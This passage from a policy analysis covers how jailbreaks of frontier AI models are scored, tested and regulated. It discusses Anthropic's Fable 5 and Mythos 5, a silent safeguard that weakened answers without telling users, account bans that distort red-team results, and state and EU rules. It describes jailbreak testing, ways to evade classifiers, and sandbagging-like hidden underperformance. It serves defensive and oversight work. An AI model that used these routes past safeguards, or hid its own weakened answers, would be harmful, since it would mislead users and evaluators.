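On this scale, the Fable 5 dispute would have been almost entirely about the first score, capability gain. By Anthropic's account the gain was zero, so the Amazon technique would be CJS-0. Sacks would presumably have scored it much higher. If a third assessor had given it a 1, the smallest possible gain, the other scores would also have counted, and some would have been high because newspapers had printed the wording within days. That one-point difference could have raised the final level well above CJS-0. Both sides would at least have known that they needed to test the capability gain.

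That score depends on a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic compares the jailbroken model with widely available tools, including other AI models, and Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. If she is right, the scores of many Fable 5 jailbreaks will fall towards CJS-0. It is unclear whether the baseline should include other companies' jailbroken models. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in July. If xAI released a much more capable model with equally weak safeguards, and the baseline included jailbroken models, Anthropic could give lower scores to jailbreaks of its own models. Each score would correctly measure how little one more jailbreak adds, even though the total danger from all the models had increased.

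Discoverability creates a different problem, because publishing a technique raises its score. The increase is reasonable, since more people can then use the technique, but it means that a researcher who reports a jailbreak in confidence gets a lower rating for it, and perhaps a slower fix, than one who posts it on social media. The draft also gives conflicting scores to a technique that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, with a full score for being easy to find and zero for being confidential. Amazon's technique was roughly in this position before the story reached the press. A full score seems right, because an attacker could soon find an easy technique independently.

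The developer also rates its own product. The rule against lowering a level stops a company from calculating CJS-3 and then arguing it down to CJS-1, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors rating their own vulnerabilities and would prefer that an industry body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, so he isn't neutral either. A simpler safeguard would be for the reporter and the developer to score each jailbreak separately and publish all eight scores.

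Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where a model is used. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the technique is the same. Software security had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. The American government used those scores for years to decide which flaws its agencies had to fix first, but has since replaced them with a method that also considers circumstances, such as whether anybody is exploiting the flaw.

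### Other scales and an outside judge

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, appeared while Fable 5 was still offline and described the severity of the jailbreak behind the suspension as contested. It notes that before launch, UK AISI had built a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic disclosed this in the model card and released the model anyway. The government didn't object to the launch, but three days later it forced the model offline over a finding that may have been less serious. Outsiders couldn't compare the severity of the two findings because there was no common scale.

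CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA jointly receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and rate its severity on four axes. These axes differ from Anthropic's. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a third set in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

| Factor | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal | 0DIN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain over existing tools | "Unlocks", including whether the help is available elsewhere | Dangerousness of the output |
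| Range of requests | Breadth | Universality | Flexibility across subjects |
| Access to the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not counted |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponization | Not a separate axis | Not counted |
| Length of the task | Not a separate axis | Depth, from single answers to long agentic work | Not counted |
| Number of companies and models affected | Not counted | Not a separate axis | 40% of the score |
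| Who assigns the rating | The developer | CAISI and the NSA | 0DIN |

These differences can change which jailbreak looks most urgent. On 0DIN's scale, a technique gets 4 points out of 10 if it works on every company's models. Anthropic's draft gives no points for the number of companies affected, so a jailbreak that works on five companies' models can get the same score as one that works only on Fable 5. A body coordinating repairs would probably prefer 0DIN's score, while a developer deciding how urgently to respond would prefer Anthropic's.

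CNAS's proposal would have been the most useful in June, mainly because someone other than Anthropic would have repeated the Amazon experiment on several models. But the NSA would be an awkward choice of assessor if, as reported, it was already pressing for export controls on the model. An assessor that neither builds models nor can ban them would be better, perhaps with CAISI and the developer each submitting evidence.

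A severity rating also has to lead to some action. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Its announcement gives no response times for less severe jailbreaks. CNAS suggests government responses ranging from requiring a patch, to limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access, but it doesn't tie each response to a rating.

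Anthropic still calls the scale an early draft and is asking for criticism. Herzog welcomed it as a "first structure" for rating and responding to jailbreaks but did not commit Amazon to using it. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that got a model to help with a biological weapon would have no CJS level.

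## When outsiders cannot see how the deployed system behaves

Amazon's researchers could tell when Fable 5's classifiers had stopped them, because the model refused one request and answered a reworded one. But Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave no sign when it acted, so a tester could have triggered it without noticing.

A red-team test covers one system with one set of safeguards on particular dates. The system customers use can differ from the tested one in four ways, each of which undermines a different conclusion from the test.

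| Gap between the tested and the deployed system | Example | Conclusion that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Silent interventions | Fable 5's weakened answers about AI development | A poor answer shows that the model can't do the task |
| Different safeguards for different customers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A result for one group of customers applies to the others |
| Classifiers changed after the test | Fable 5's biology classifier | The current classifier is as strong as the tested one |
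| Account monitoring and bans | OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious accounts | Attackers will need about as long as the testers did |

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. The next day, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted a paragraph from it about a safeguard covering requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would answer these requests with reduced abilities, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". By contrast, when Fable 5's other new classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic listed several ways of reducing Fable 5's abilities, including changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activations. It estimated that the safeguard would affect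 about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models can speed up the development of their successors, and it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the ban would not stop the people most willing to break those terms.

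Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Making the safeguard visible would address Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection to unequal access.

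On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but announced that flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company now also cited national security, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

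Anthropic replaced the description of the safeguard in its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. The changelog records the change but doesn't reproduce the old paragraph, which survives in copies such as Willison's. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on launch day needs that paragraph to interpret the results, so developers should keep old versions of these documents online.

Outsiders learned about the safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it, not because a user or tester detected it. Anthropic disclosed the policy but hid each use of the safeguard. A developer that hid both could probably have kept using such a safeguard for much longer without outsiders knowing.

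### How hard a rare intervention is to find

Suppose a tester sends requests drawn at random from all of Anthropic's traffic, and each has a 0.03% chance of triggering the safeguard. The chance of triggering it at least once in n requests is 1 − 0.9997ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests.

No outsider has a random sample of Anthropic's traffic. Most organisations would never have triggered the safeguard, but the few that did may have triggered it often. If all the affected requests, 0.03% of traffic, came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all traffic, the share would be 3%. The overall figure of 0.03% is therefore compatible with frequent interference in the work of a few AI labs.

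A tester who suspects such a safeguard can ask only about the subjects it covers and will trigger it much sooner. However, one disappointing answer proves nothing, because models often give disappointing answers. The tester has to compare success rates. Suppose the model normally completes 80% of a set of tasks, but only 70% when the safeguard weakens it. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of tasks needed in each of two groups is:

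n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

This assumes the safeguard acts on every task in one of the groups. If it acts on only one task in ten, the average success rate falls from 80% to 79%, and the tester needs more than 25,000 tasks per group.

Tests of long engineering projects are much smaller. FrontierSWE, which Anthropic ran on Fable 5, has 17 problems, some of which involve designing new training methods, and allows 20 hours for each. Its continuous scoring gives more information than a pass or fail, but so few problems would still reveal only a severe weakening.

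Outsiders also have trouble finding a fair comparison group. The best one is the same model doing the same tasks without the safeguard, but the developer decides who gets that version. An outsider could compare tasks about AI development with tasks about other subjects, but would have to guess whether the two sets are equally hard.

### Weak answers and low scores

Red-teamers judge an attack by the content of the model's answer. A poor answer may mean that the model never had the knowledge, that the jailbreak made the model less capable, or that a safeguard silently weakened the answer. The difference matters to the developer because a model that lacks the knowledge needs no safeguard for that request, while protection that comes from a safeguard will disappear once somebody gets past it. The tester can correctly record that the attack failed, since a real attacker would have got the same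 answer, but can't tell how close it came to succeeding.

Silent interventions can also look like ordinary bugs. Anthropic reports in the system card that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. The company knew the safeguard was on and could compare the results with those of the unmodified model. An outsider who saw the same failures would probably have concluded that the model was unreliable.

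Even visible safeguards can make a model's capabilities harder to measure. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a released model can hide the most it is able to do. Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, illustrate the problem. Mythos 5, the underlying model, scored 88.0%. Fable 5, the public version with safeguards, scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8, an older public model, scored 82.7%. Someone who could test only the two public models would find the new one ahead by 1.6 percentage points, although the underlying model was ahead by 5.3. Part of these gaps could be chance, since Anthropic based the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scores on 445 runs each.

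Because the fallbacks were visible, Anthropic could report that they occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's runs. If they caused the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they lowered the score in affected runs by about 18 points on average. A tester who can see which runs fell back can report them separately, but with a silent safeguard the tester would see only the lower score and have no reason to doubt it.

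The distortion is especially harmful in the subject Anthropic chose, because governments and researchers want to know how much AI models can speed up AI research. Rapid acceleration could leave little time to make new systems safe. Outsiders who tried to measure this with Fable 5 at launch may have tested a deliberately weakened model and so underestimated the risk.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access to the model's reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal or underperformance from a real limit on ability. This works best when the model's own reasoning leads it to hold back. If the developer changes the prompt or the activations, the model may reason as well as it can and still do badly, with no sign of the cause in its reasoning.

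### For and against keeping a block silent

Willison (2026) also reproduced Anthropic's explanation for originally choosing an invisible safeguard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible one can target a narrower range of requests, so Anthropic could launch sooner with very few false positives.

The argument for withholding notice has some merit. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt failed and can try another. Without the notice, the attacker has to judge the quality of every answer. How much this slows an attack depends on how easily the attacker can check the answers. Someone who asks for faster training code can run and time it, but someone who asks how to grow a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover that a step was wrong. Silence should therefore work better in biology than in AI development,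 yet Anthropic used it in AI development and gave visible notices in biology. It may have had good reason to avoid silence in biology, since a quietly corrupted answer could injure an honest scientist.

The first objection to silently weakening a model's answers is that users get worse help than the product could give and don't know to look elsewhere. Goldman reports that critics thought a tool should either do what the user asked or admit that it wouldn't. Counting false positives hides this harm, because a silent mistake does more damage than a visible one. Suppose, for illustration, that a silent safeguard weakens 300 answers in a million, 30 of them by mistake. A visible safeguard has to be broader to withstand probing, so it flags 3,000 requests, 2,730 of them by mistake. That is 91 times as many mistakes, but each of those users knows that a weaker model has answered and can decide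 what to do about it, while the 30 users who weren't told may rely on bad advice.

Nobody can report those 30 mistakes either. When false positives are visible, users complain, which helps the developer find its classifier's errors. When the classifier is silent, the developer has to find them by itself, so its estimate of 30 could easily be too low. Silence also affects people who never trigger the safeguard. Once users know it exists, anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning has reason to suspect interference, and researchers who publish evaluations in the field have to mention the possibility.

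Anthropic also had a commercial interest in holding back competitors. Its safety concern may still have been sincere, but outsiders could hardly check whether a silent safeguard stayed within its announced limits. The case for visibility seems stronger for a product that the general public uses, mainly because silence removes the evidence of whether the safeguard works as the developer claims.

One option between full silence and an immediate notice is for the developer to disclose each intervention only to auditors, who would check how often the safeguard acts, on what subjects, and how often by mistake. Attackers would learn nothing from this, and outsiders would have a reason to believe the 0.03% figure. But users and researchers who aren't auditors would still get bad answers without knowing it.

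A delayed notice would help more people. If the developer told customers after a week which answers it had weakened, researchers could remove those results before publishing. An attacker who needs 20 rounds of adjustment, each based on the result of the last, would take 20 weeks instead of an afternoon. Attackers could shorten this by trying many variations at once, and a delayed notice would not help anyone who had already acted on a bad answer.

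The developer could also warn everyone who asks about a sensitive subject that the answer may be weaker than usual, without confirming whether it is. Users would know to double-check, but they would soon ignore the warning if it appeared on every question about machine learning.

### One model, several sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 behave differently on hacking tasks, but they share the same weights, so people can easily mistake a test of one for a test of the other. Anthropic had Mythos 5 attempt 410 runs of a test that involves exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have flagged 407 of them. If testers report that Fable 5 withstands misuse in cyberattacks, the public learns nothing about what a Mythos 5 customer could do.

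The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API and 96% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model standing instructions. The API figure has a margin of error of 14 points, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is clearly large. A tester who used only Claude.ai would miss a problem that users might face in another company's app if that company had not written similar instructions.

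OpenAI places fewer limits on security work for customers whose identity it has checked. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request trusted access for a whole team, to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for security work that its classifiers might otherwise interrupt. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer asks GPT-5.5 for a working exploit of a known flaw. By default, the system flags the chat, or the model declines and offers defensive help. The division is sharper with GPT-6 Astra, whose standard release refuses even to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI planned to let a group of testers do advanced cybersecurity work first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue to expand defensive use.

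The case for tiers of access is that an identity check might distinguish a defender from an attacker, which a classifier can't do by reading one conversation. Anthropic has a similar programme in biology, which gives life scientists versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive safeguards. But tiers let an attacker get dangerous help either by jailbreaking the public version or by getting into the permissive one. If an approved company has 500 employees with access, a single stolen login may be enough. A red-team test of the public version measures only how hard that version is to jailbreak. To test the other route, the developer could ask testers to apply for trusted access under false identities, with the knowledge of a few senior staff.

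Testers sometimes attack a system that no ordinary customer uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak resistance measured without the production safeguards, to test the model's own training. The results therefore probably understate how hard the complete product is to break. Before Fable 5 launched, most outside testers attacked a modified Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. They included participants in the main bug bounty, who made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

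That bounty used the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, because a probe reads a model's internal activations and Anthropic had to train a separate one for each model. The only direct evidence about Fable 5 from these competitions is a private one in which testers made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded. If attempts were independent, 2,000 failures would give a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate, about 50 times higher than the 0.003% that 100,000 failures would give. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems weren't identical. It also points out that participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block and had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

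### Classifiers that change after the test

A product's safeguards can change without its name changing. Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 system card that it updates classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and called its safety results a snapshot from early June. Two months later it deliberately loosened the biology classifier, so a clean result from June no longer shows that the current biology safeguards are hard to break.

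Before the August change, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback on the classifier's rewritten rules, but its announcement mentions no new red-teaming by outsiders. Experts can spot a badly drawn boundary by reviewing the rules, but that doesn't show them whether the retrained classifier applies the rules correctly when someone tries to evade it.

The model that answers flagged questions had also changed. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers passed flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8, but by August they were using the newer Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to an attacker. Still, if a tester concluded in June that flagged questions get harmless answers, that conclusion was about Opus 4.8.

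The headline 85% cut in biology fallbacks doesn't show whether the change was safe. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one flags 1,500. The cut is 85% whether those 1,500 include all ten dangerous requests or only five.

A basic retest would be quick. Testers could send 100 plainly dangerous requests and fail the classifier if it missed five or more. A classifier that catches 99% of such requests would pass more than 99% of the time, and one that catches only 90% would fail about 98% of the time. Testing the new version against jailbreaks would take much longer, because testers would have to look for attacks tailored to it.

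A safeguard's past failures are usually more informative about its current version than its past successes. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, developed a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch, but the testers adapted their approach to the final configuration in five days. If testers have broken one version, it is reasonable to expect that somebody can break the next with some extra work. But a new version may be weaker than one that testers failed to break, especially if the developer changed it to block less.

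### Bans and restrictions that testers don't meet

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an account's history can affect a test. When OpenAI introduced this coding model in February 2026, its classifiers sent suspicious cybersecurity requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. At first, OpenAI notified users of the switch only in a preview version of one command-line tool, so some customers got the weaker model without being told. The company promised to add notices elsewhere within days.

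In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News thread, a user posted the technical record of a response, which showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The user complained that they were still being switched to another model after verifying their identity. OpenAI apparently meant to notify users of the switch but hadn't finished the notices. For testers at the time, the effect was much the same as if OpenAI had deliberately withheld the information.

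The restrictions could also apply to a whole account. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a personal blog post, OpenAI may reroute all of a user's requests after repeated flags, until the user gets trusted access or the restriction ends. API customers could temporarily lose access, according to a passage from OpenAI that a user quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, an OpenAI forum thread. They did get an explicit error message. OpenAI planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests in most cases.

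Such restrictions can make a classifier look stronger than it is. Suppose 2% of attacks get past it, and a tester sends 1,000 attacks from one account. After the first 100, the developer restricts the account without telling the tester, and every later attack fails. The tester can expect two successes instead of 20 and would report a success rate of 0.2%. An attacker who opens a new account every 50 attempts would still succeed 2% of the time.

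OpenAI's newer safeguards make test results depend even more on which user sends the request. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and it also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. A jailbreak that fails from a tester's well-used account may therefore work from a new one, and a developer that tries to reproduce a report from a clean account may be testing a more permissive system than the reporter did. The safety overview in the system card doesn't mention whether flagged users find out that they have been flagged.

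Exempting testers from bans, as OpenAI did for UK AISI, avoids this problem, but their search times then leave out the delay that bans cause real attackers. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 300 flagged attempts and the developer bans an account after 20. An attacker would need 15 accounts. If each takes a day to set up, the search takes at least two weeks, even if an exempt tester could finish in 30 hours. If the attacker can buy accounts in bulk, the bans add almost no time.

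Testers can't detect some monitoring from the answers they get. OpenAI checks Astra's traffic for misaligned behaviour by the model asynchronously, so the check doesn't delay the response. If a developer monitors users the same way, a tester who gets a prohibited answer can't tell whether it has triggered an alert that will lead to a ban an hour later. The tester would record a success, while the developer might consider the safeguards to have worked, since they caught the user after the answer was given. Whether an hour is soon enough depends on how much the attacker can do with one answer.

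### Partial remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to label every response with a version identifier that names the model and its safeguards. The model name in the response let the Hacker News user confirm OpenAI's rerouting, but a model name alone would not have revealed Fable 5's original safeguard, because Fable 5 was still the model answering. The identifier also has to cover the classifier's version and any change to the prompt or the activations. It is still only the developer's own statement, so it helps when the developer forgets to give notice or people confuse versions, but not when the developer wants to mislead people.

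Developers could also publish a dated notice whenever they change a safeguard. Testers would then know which of their results were out of date, and customers would know why an application had started failing. A short notice, such as "we retrained the biology classifier and it now blocks less", gives attackers little information, though it tells them that old attacks may be worth retrying. A developer might reasonably delay a notice about an emergency repair. A developer that adjusts its classifiers every few days should highlight the changes that affect what the system blocks, because few people will read such frequent notices.

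A notice doesn't show whether the new version works well, so somebody has to test it again. Full human red-teaming after each change would be too slow and expensive, so the amount of testing should depend on the change. After a small adjustment, a developer could automatically replay every attack that has ever worked. OpenAI uses this kind of regression testing to check Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. After a change as large as the August rewrite, outsiders should also look for new attacks, because replaying old ones can't reveal a weakness that the change introduced. Auditors would also benefit from keeping access to the old version. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access so that evaluators can repeat their tests after an update. Without the old version, a tester who gets a different result can't tell whether the system changed or the first result was a fluke.

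Silent interventions and account restrictions are easiest to check from the developer's own logs. If a developer claims that a safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests, auditors who examine 100,000 requests chosen at random would expect to find about 30 interventions, and anything from roughly 20 to 40 would fit the claim. To find out how often the safeguard acts by mistake, they should sample the interventions directly. A sample of 300 would give the error rate to within about six percentage points.

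The developer keeps the logs, so auditors also need to know that the logs are complete. They could send their own requests from ordinary accounts, including some that should trigger the safeguard, and check that each one appears in the log with the right label. Privacy is the greater difficulty, because the logs contain customers' conversations. Auditors might have to work on the developer's premises, or see only the flagged requests with names removed.

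Outsiders without access to logs can still check for model substitution by sending the same tasks at different times, or from different accounts, and comparing the success rates. The closer the two models' success rates are, the more tasks this takes. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Fable 5 scored 95.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so telling them apart would take about 285 tasks per group at the same error rates as before. On Anthropic's test of writing exploits for Firefox, Mythos 5 fully succeeded in 88.4% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so ten tasks per group would be plenty.

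These checks are much better at detecting that a whole model has been replaced than at detecting a narrow safeguard. Fable 5's original safeguard would hardly have affected the results of a general programming test, because few of the tasks involve training frontier models. A developer could also recognise a public test and leave the model's answers to it unaltered, so testers need tasks of their own, sent from accounts that look like any other customer's. If the success rate falls, the cause may be a silent safeguard, but it may equally be a routine update or a technical fault. The tester can ask the developer for an explanation, but only somebody with access to the logs can check whether it is true.

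## What laws and company commitments require

Developers mostly decide for themselves who may read their logs and who may attack their classifiers. Laws and codes written since 2025 limit this freedom a little, mainly by requiring developers to document what they do. None of the instruments compared below clearly requires a developer to have outsiders attack a safety classifier before release.

"Evaluation" can mean testing a model or testing its classifiers. An evaluator measuring how much a model understands about viruses needs the classifiers off because they block the answers, so checking whether the classifiers work requires a separate test with them on. A company that arranges only the first test can still truthfully report that outsiders evaluated its model.

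| Question | EU code of practice | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 53) and New York (RAISE Act) | US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Anthropic's offer to the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No, but it is a way to show compliance with binding duties | Yes, in stages from January 2027 | Yes, California's since January 2026 and New York's from January 2027 | No | No |
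| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes, with two exemptions | No, but the developer must describe how it uses outsiders | As in Illinois | No, developers may offer access | Anthropic offers this for some models |
| Must outsiders test the classifiers? | Not clearly stated, though safeguards must withstand jailbreaking | No, but the same duty to describe applies | As in Illinois | Not mentioned | Anthropic offers this for some models |
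| Before or after release? | Before, with more access afterwards | No testing date, but a report at release and yearly audits from 2028 | No testing date, but a report at release | Before | Before, and again when safeguards change |
| Who sees the results? | The EU's AI Office, almost without redactions | Auditors in full, the state and the public with redactions | The public, in summary | Federal agencies | Government partners |
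| What must the developer publish? | A summary, if needed to deal with the risks | Its framework, a report at release and the audit report | Its framework and a report at release | Nothing | Nothing |
| What may it withhold from the public? | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Much the same as in Illinois | No limits stated | No limits stated |

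### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission, these are the few companies that make the most advanced models. A company can help show that it meets these duties by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what signatories promise on safety and security.

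Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act.

The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and lists input and output filters among the possible safeguards. It doesn't define "sufficiently". A signatory that relied on filters would have trouble arguing that it met the standard if its model was as easy to jailbreak as FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 to be. It is much less clear whether a signatory would meet the standard if experts took six hours to jailbreak its model, as they did with GPT-5.5.

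Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model before release. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. A company can skip this step if its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must justify either exemption to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A company could arguably meet the requirement by having outsiders measure only what the unprotected model can do, while its own staff test the classifiers.

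The code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose matching each standard to one of their access levels: black-box for best practice, grey-box for the state of the art, and white-box for something more innovative. If they are right, a company could defend the lowest level as appropriate, although Charnock and colleagues would reserve it for minor updates and low-risk models.

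The AI Office gets far more information than the public does. A signatory's report must describe every safeguard and its limitations, give all relevant evaluation results, and compare the risk with safeguards on and off. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a company claims its classifiers stopped every attack, the AI Office can read a few of the attacks and judge whether they were serious. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

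The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance. A signatory has to submit the report by the day it puts the model on the market. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version first. By the time the full report arrives, many people could already be using a model with weak classifiers.

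The public gets a high-level summary of the risks and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove anything whose disclosure would make the safeguards less effective. A company could try to use this exception to hide an embarrassing success rate.

### A right to publish after release

The code's strongest provisions for outside evaluators apply after a model's release. Unless the model is about as safe as an established one, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then compare the answers they get by jailbreaking the market version with those from the less protected version.

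Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against any of these evaluators who follow certain rules, which amounts to a safe harbor. Signatories also can't delay or block publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days unless the case is exceptional. Anthropic's biology bounty has no such limit.

It isn't clear that a bounty participant could use this right, because the company publishes the criteria for evaluators, selects the evaluators, and could argue that bounty hunters are a separate group. The company can also delay publication longer if publishing would materially increase the systemic risk. That exception would clearly cover a working prompt for biological weapons, but probably not the bare fact that three of ten testers broke the classifier.

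The code is less clear about classifiers that change after release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its original case for releasing it, the company must complete a new risk assessment and update its report before the change goes live. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026 would be a hard case under this rule. The better reading is that such a change counts, because the code is supposed to be read in light of its purpose and the case for releasing Fable 5 depended heavily on its classifiers. A lawyer could still argue that a separate classifier isn't part of "a model".

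### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois has the most demanding of the three state laws. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state's House passed it 110 to 0 in May 2026, and it became law in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as generally similar to the California and New York laws, except that it requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states requires such audits.

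The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company approaches "using third parties" to assess these risks and how well its mitigations work.

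Mitigations include classifiers, so the Illinois law covers outside tests of them, but a company only has to describe its approach to these tests. It could write that it invites outsiders to test its safeguards where appropriate, which would commit it to almost nothing. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws also require large developers to describe their practices, and calls the audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from them.

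When a large company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A sentence naming two testing companies might satisfy the last requirement. These requirements don't include saying whether the classifiers were on during testing, how long testing lasted or how many attacks succeeded. The company also defines in its own framework which modifications are large enough to need a new report, so it could write a definition that excludes retraining a classifier.

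The yearly audits start in 2028. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking. The company must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

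The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and with its own framework, and doesn't have to attack any system themselves. If the company promised in its framework that outsiders would spend 1,000 hours attacking every new classifier, the auditor can ask for proof that they did. But a company that promised only "suitable external testing" might pass after having one consultant test a classifier for an afternoon.

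The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban could matter more for classifiers than the audits do. If a company announced that outsiders found no universal jailbreak, but left out that they tested an older version or that one tester succeeded, the state's attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading even if it was literally true. That risk would give companies a legal reason to say which system the testers attacked.

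Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of material they removed and why, so a reader would at least learn that a number is missing. The state also normally sees the audit report in redacted form, so Illinois officials may know less about a classifier than the AI Office does.

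Employees can also report hidden results to officials. Illinois protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. This protection doesn't cover an outside red-teamer under a non-disclosure agreement, who may know more about the classifier's weaknesses than most of the staff.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. Later violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. Only the attorney general can sue, so researchers and victims cannot use the law to force a company to publish its test results.

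### The federal order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a week before Fable 5 came out. It requires agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The head of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

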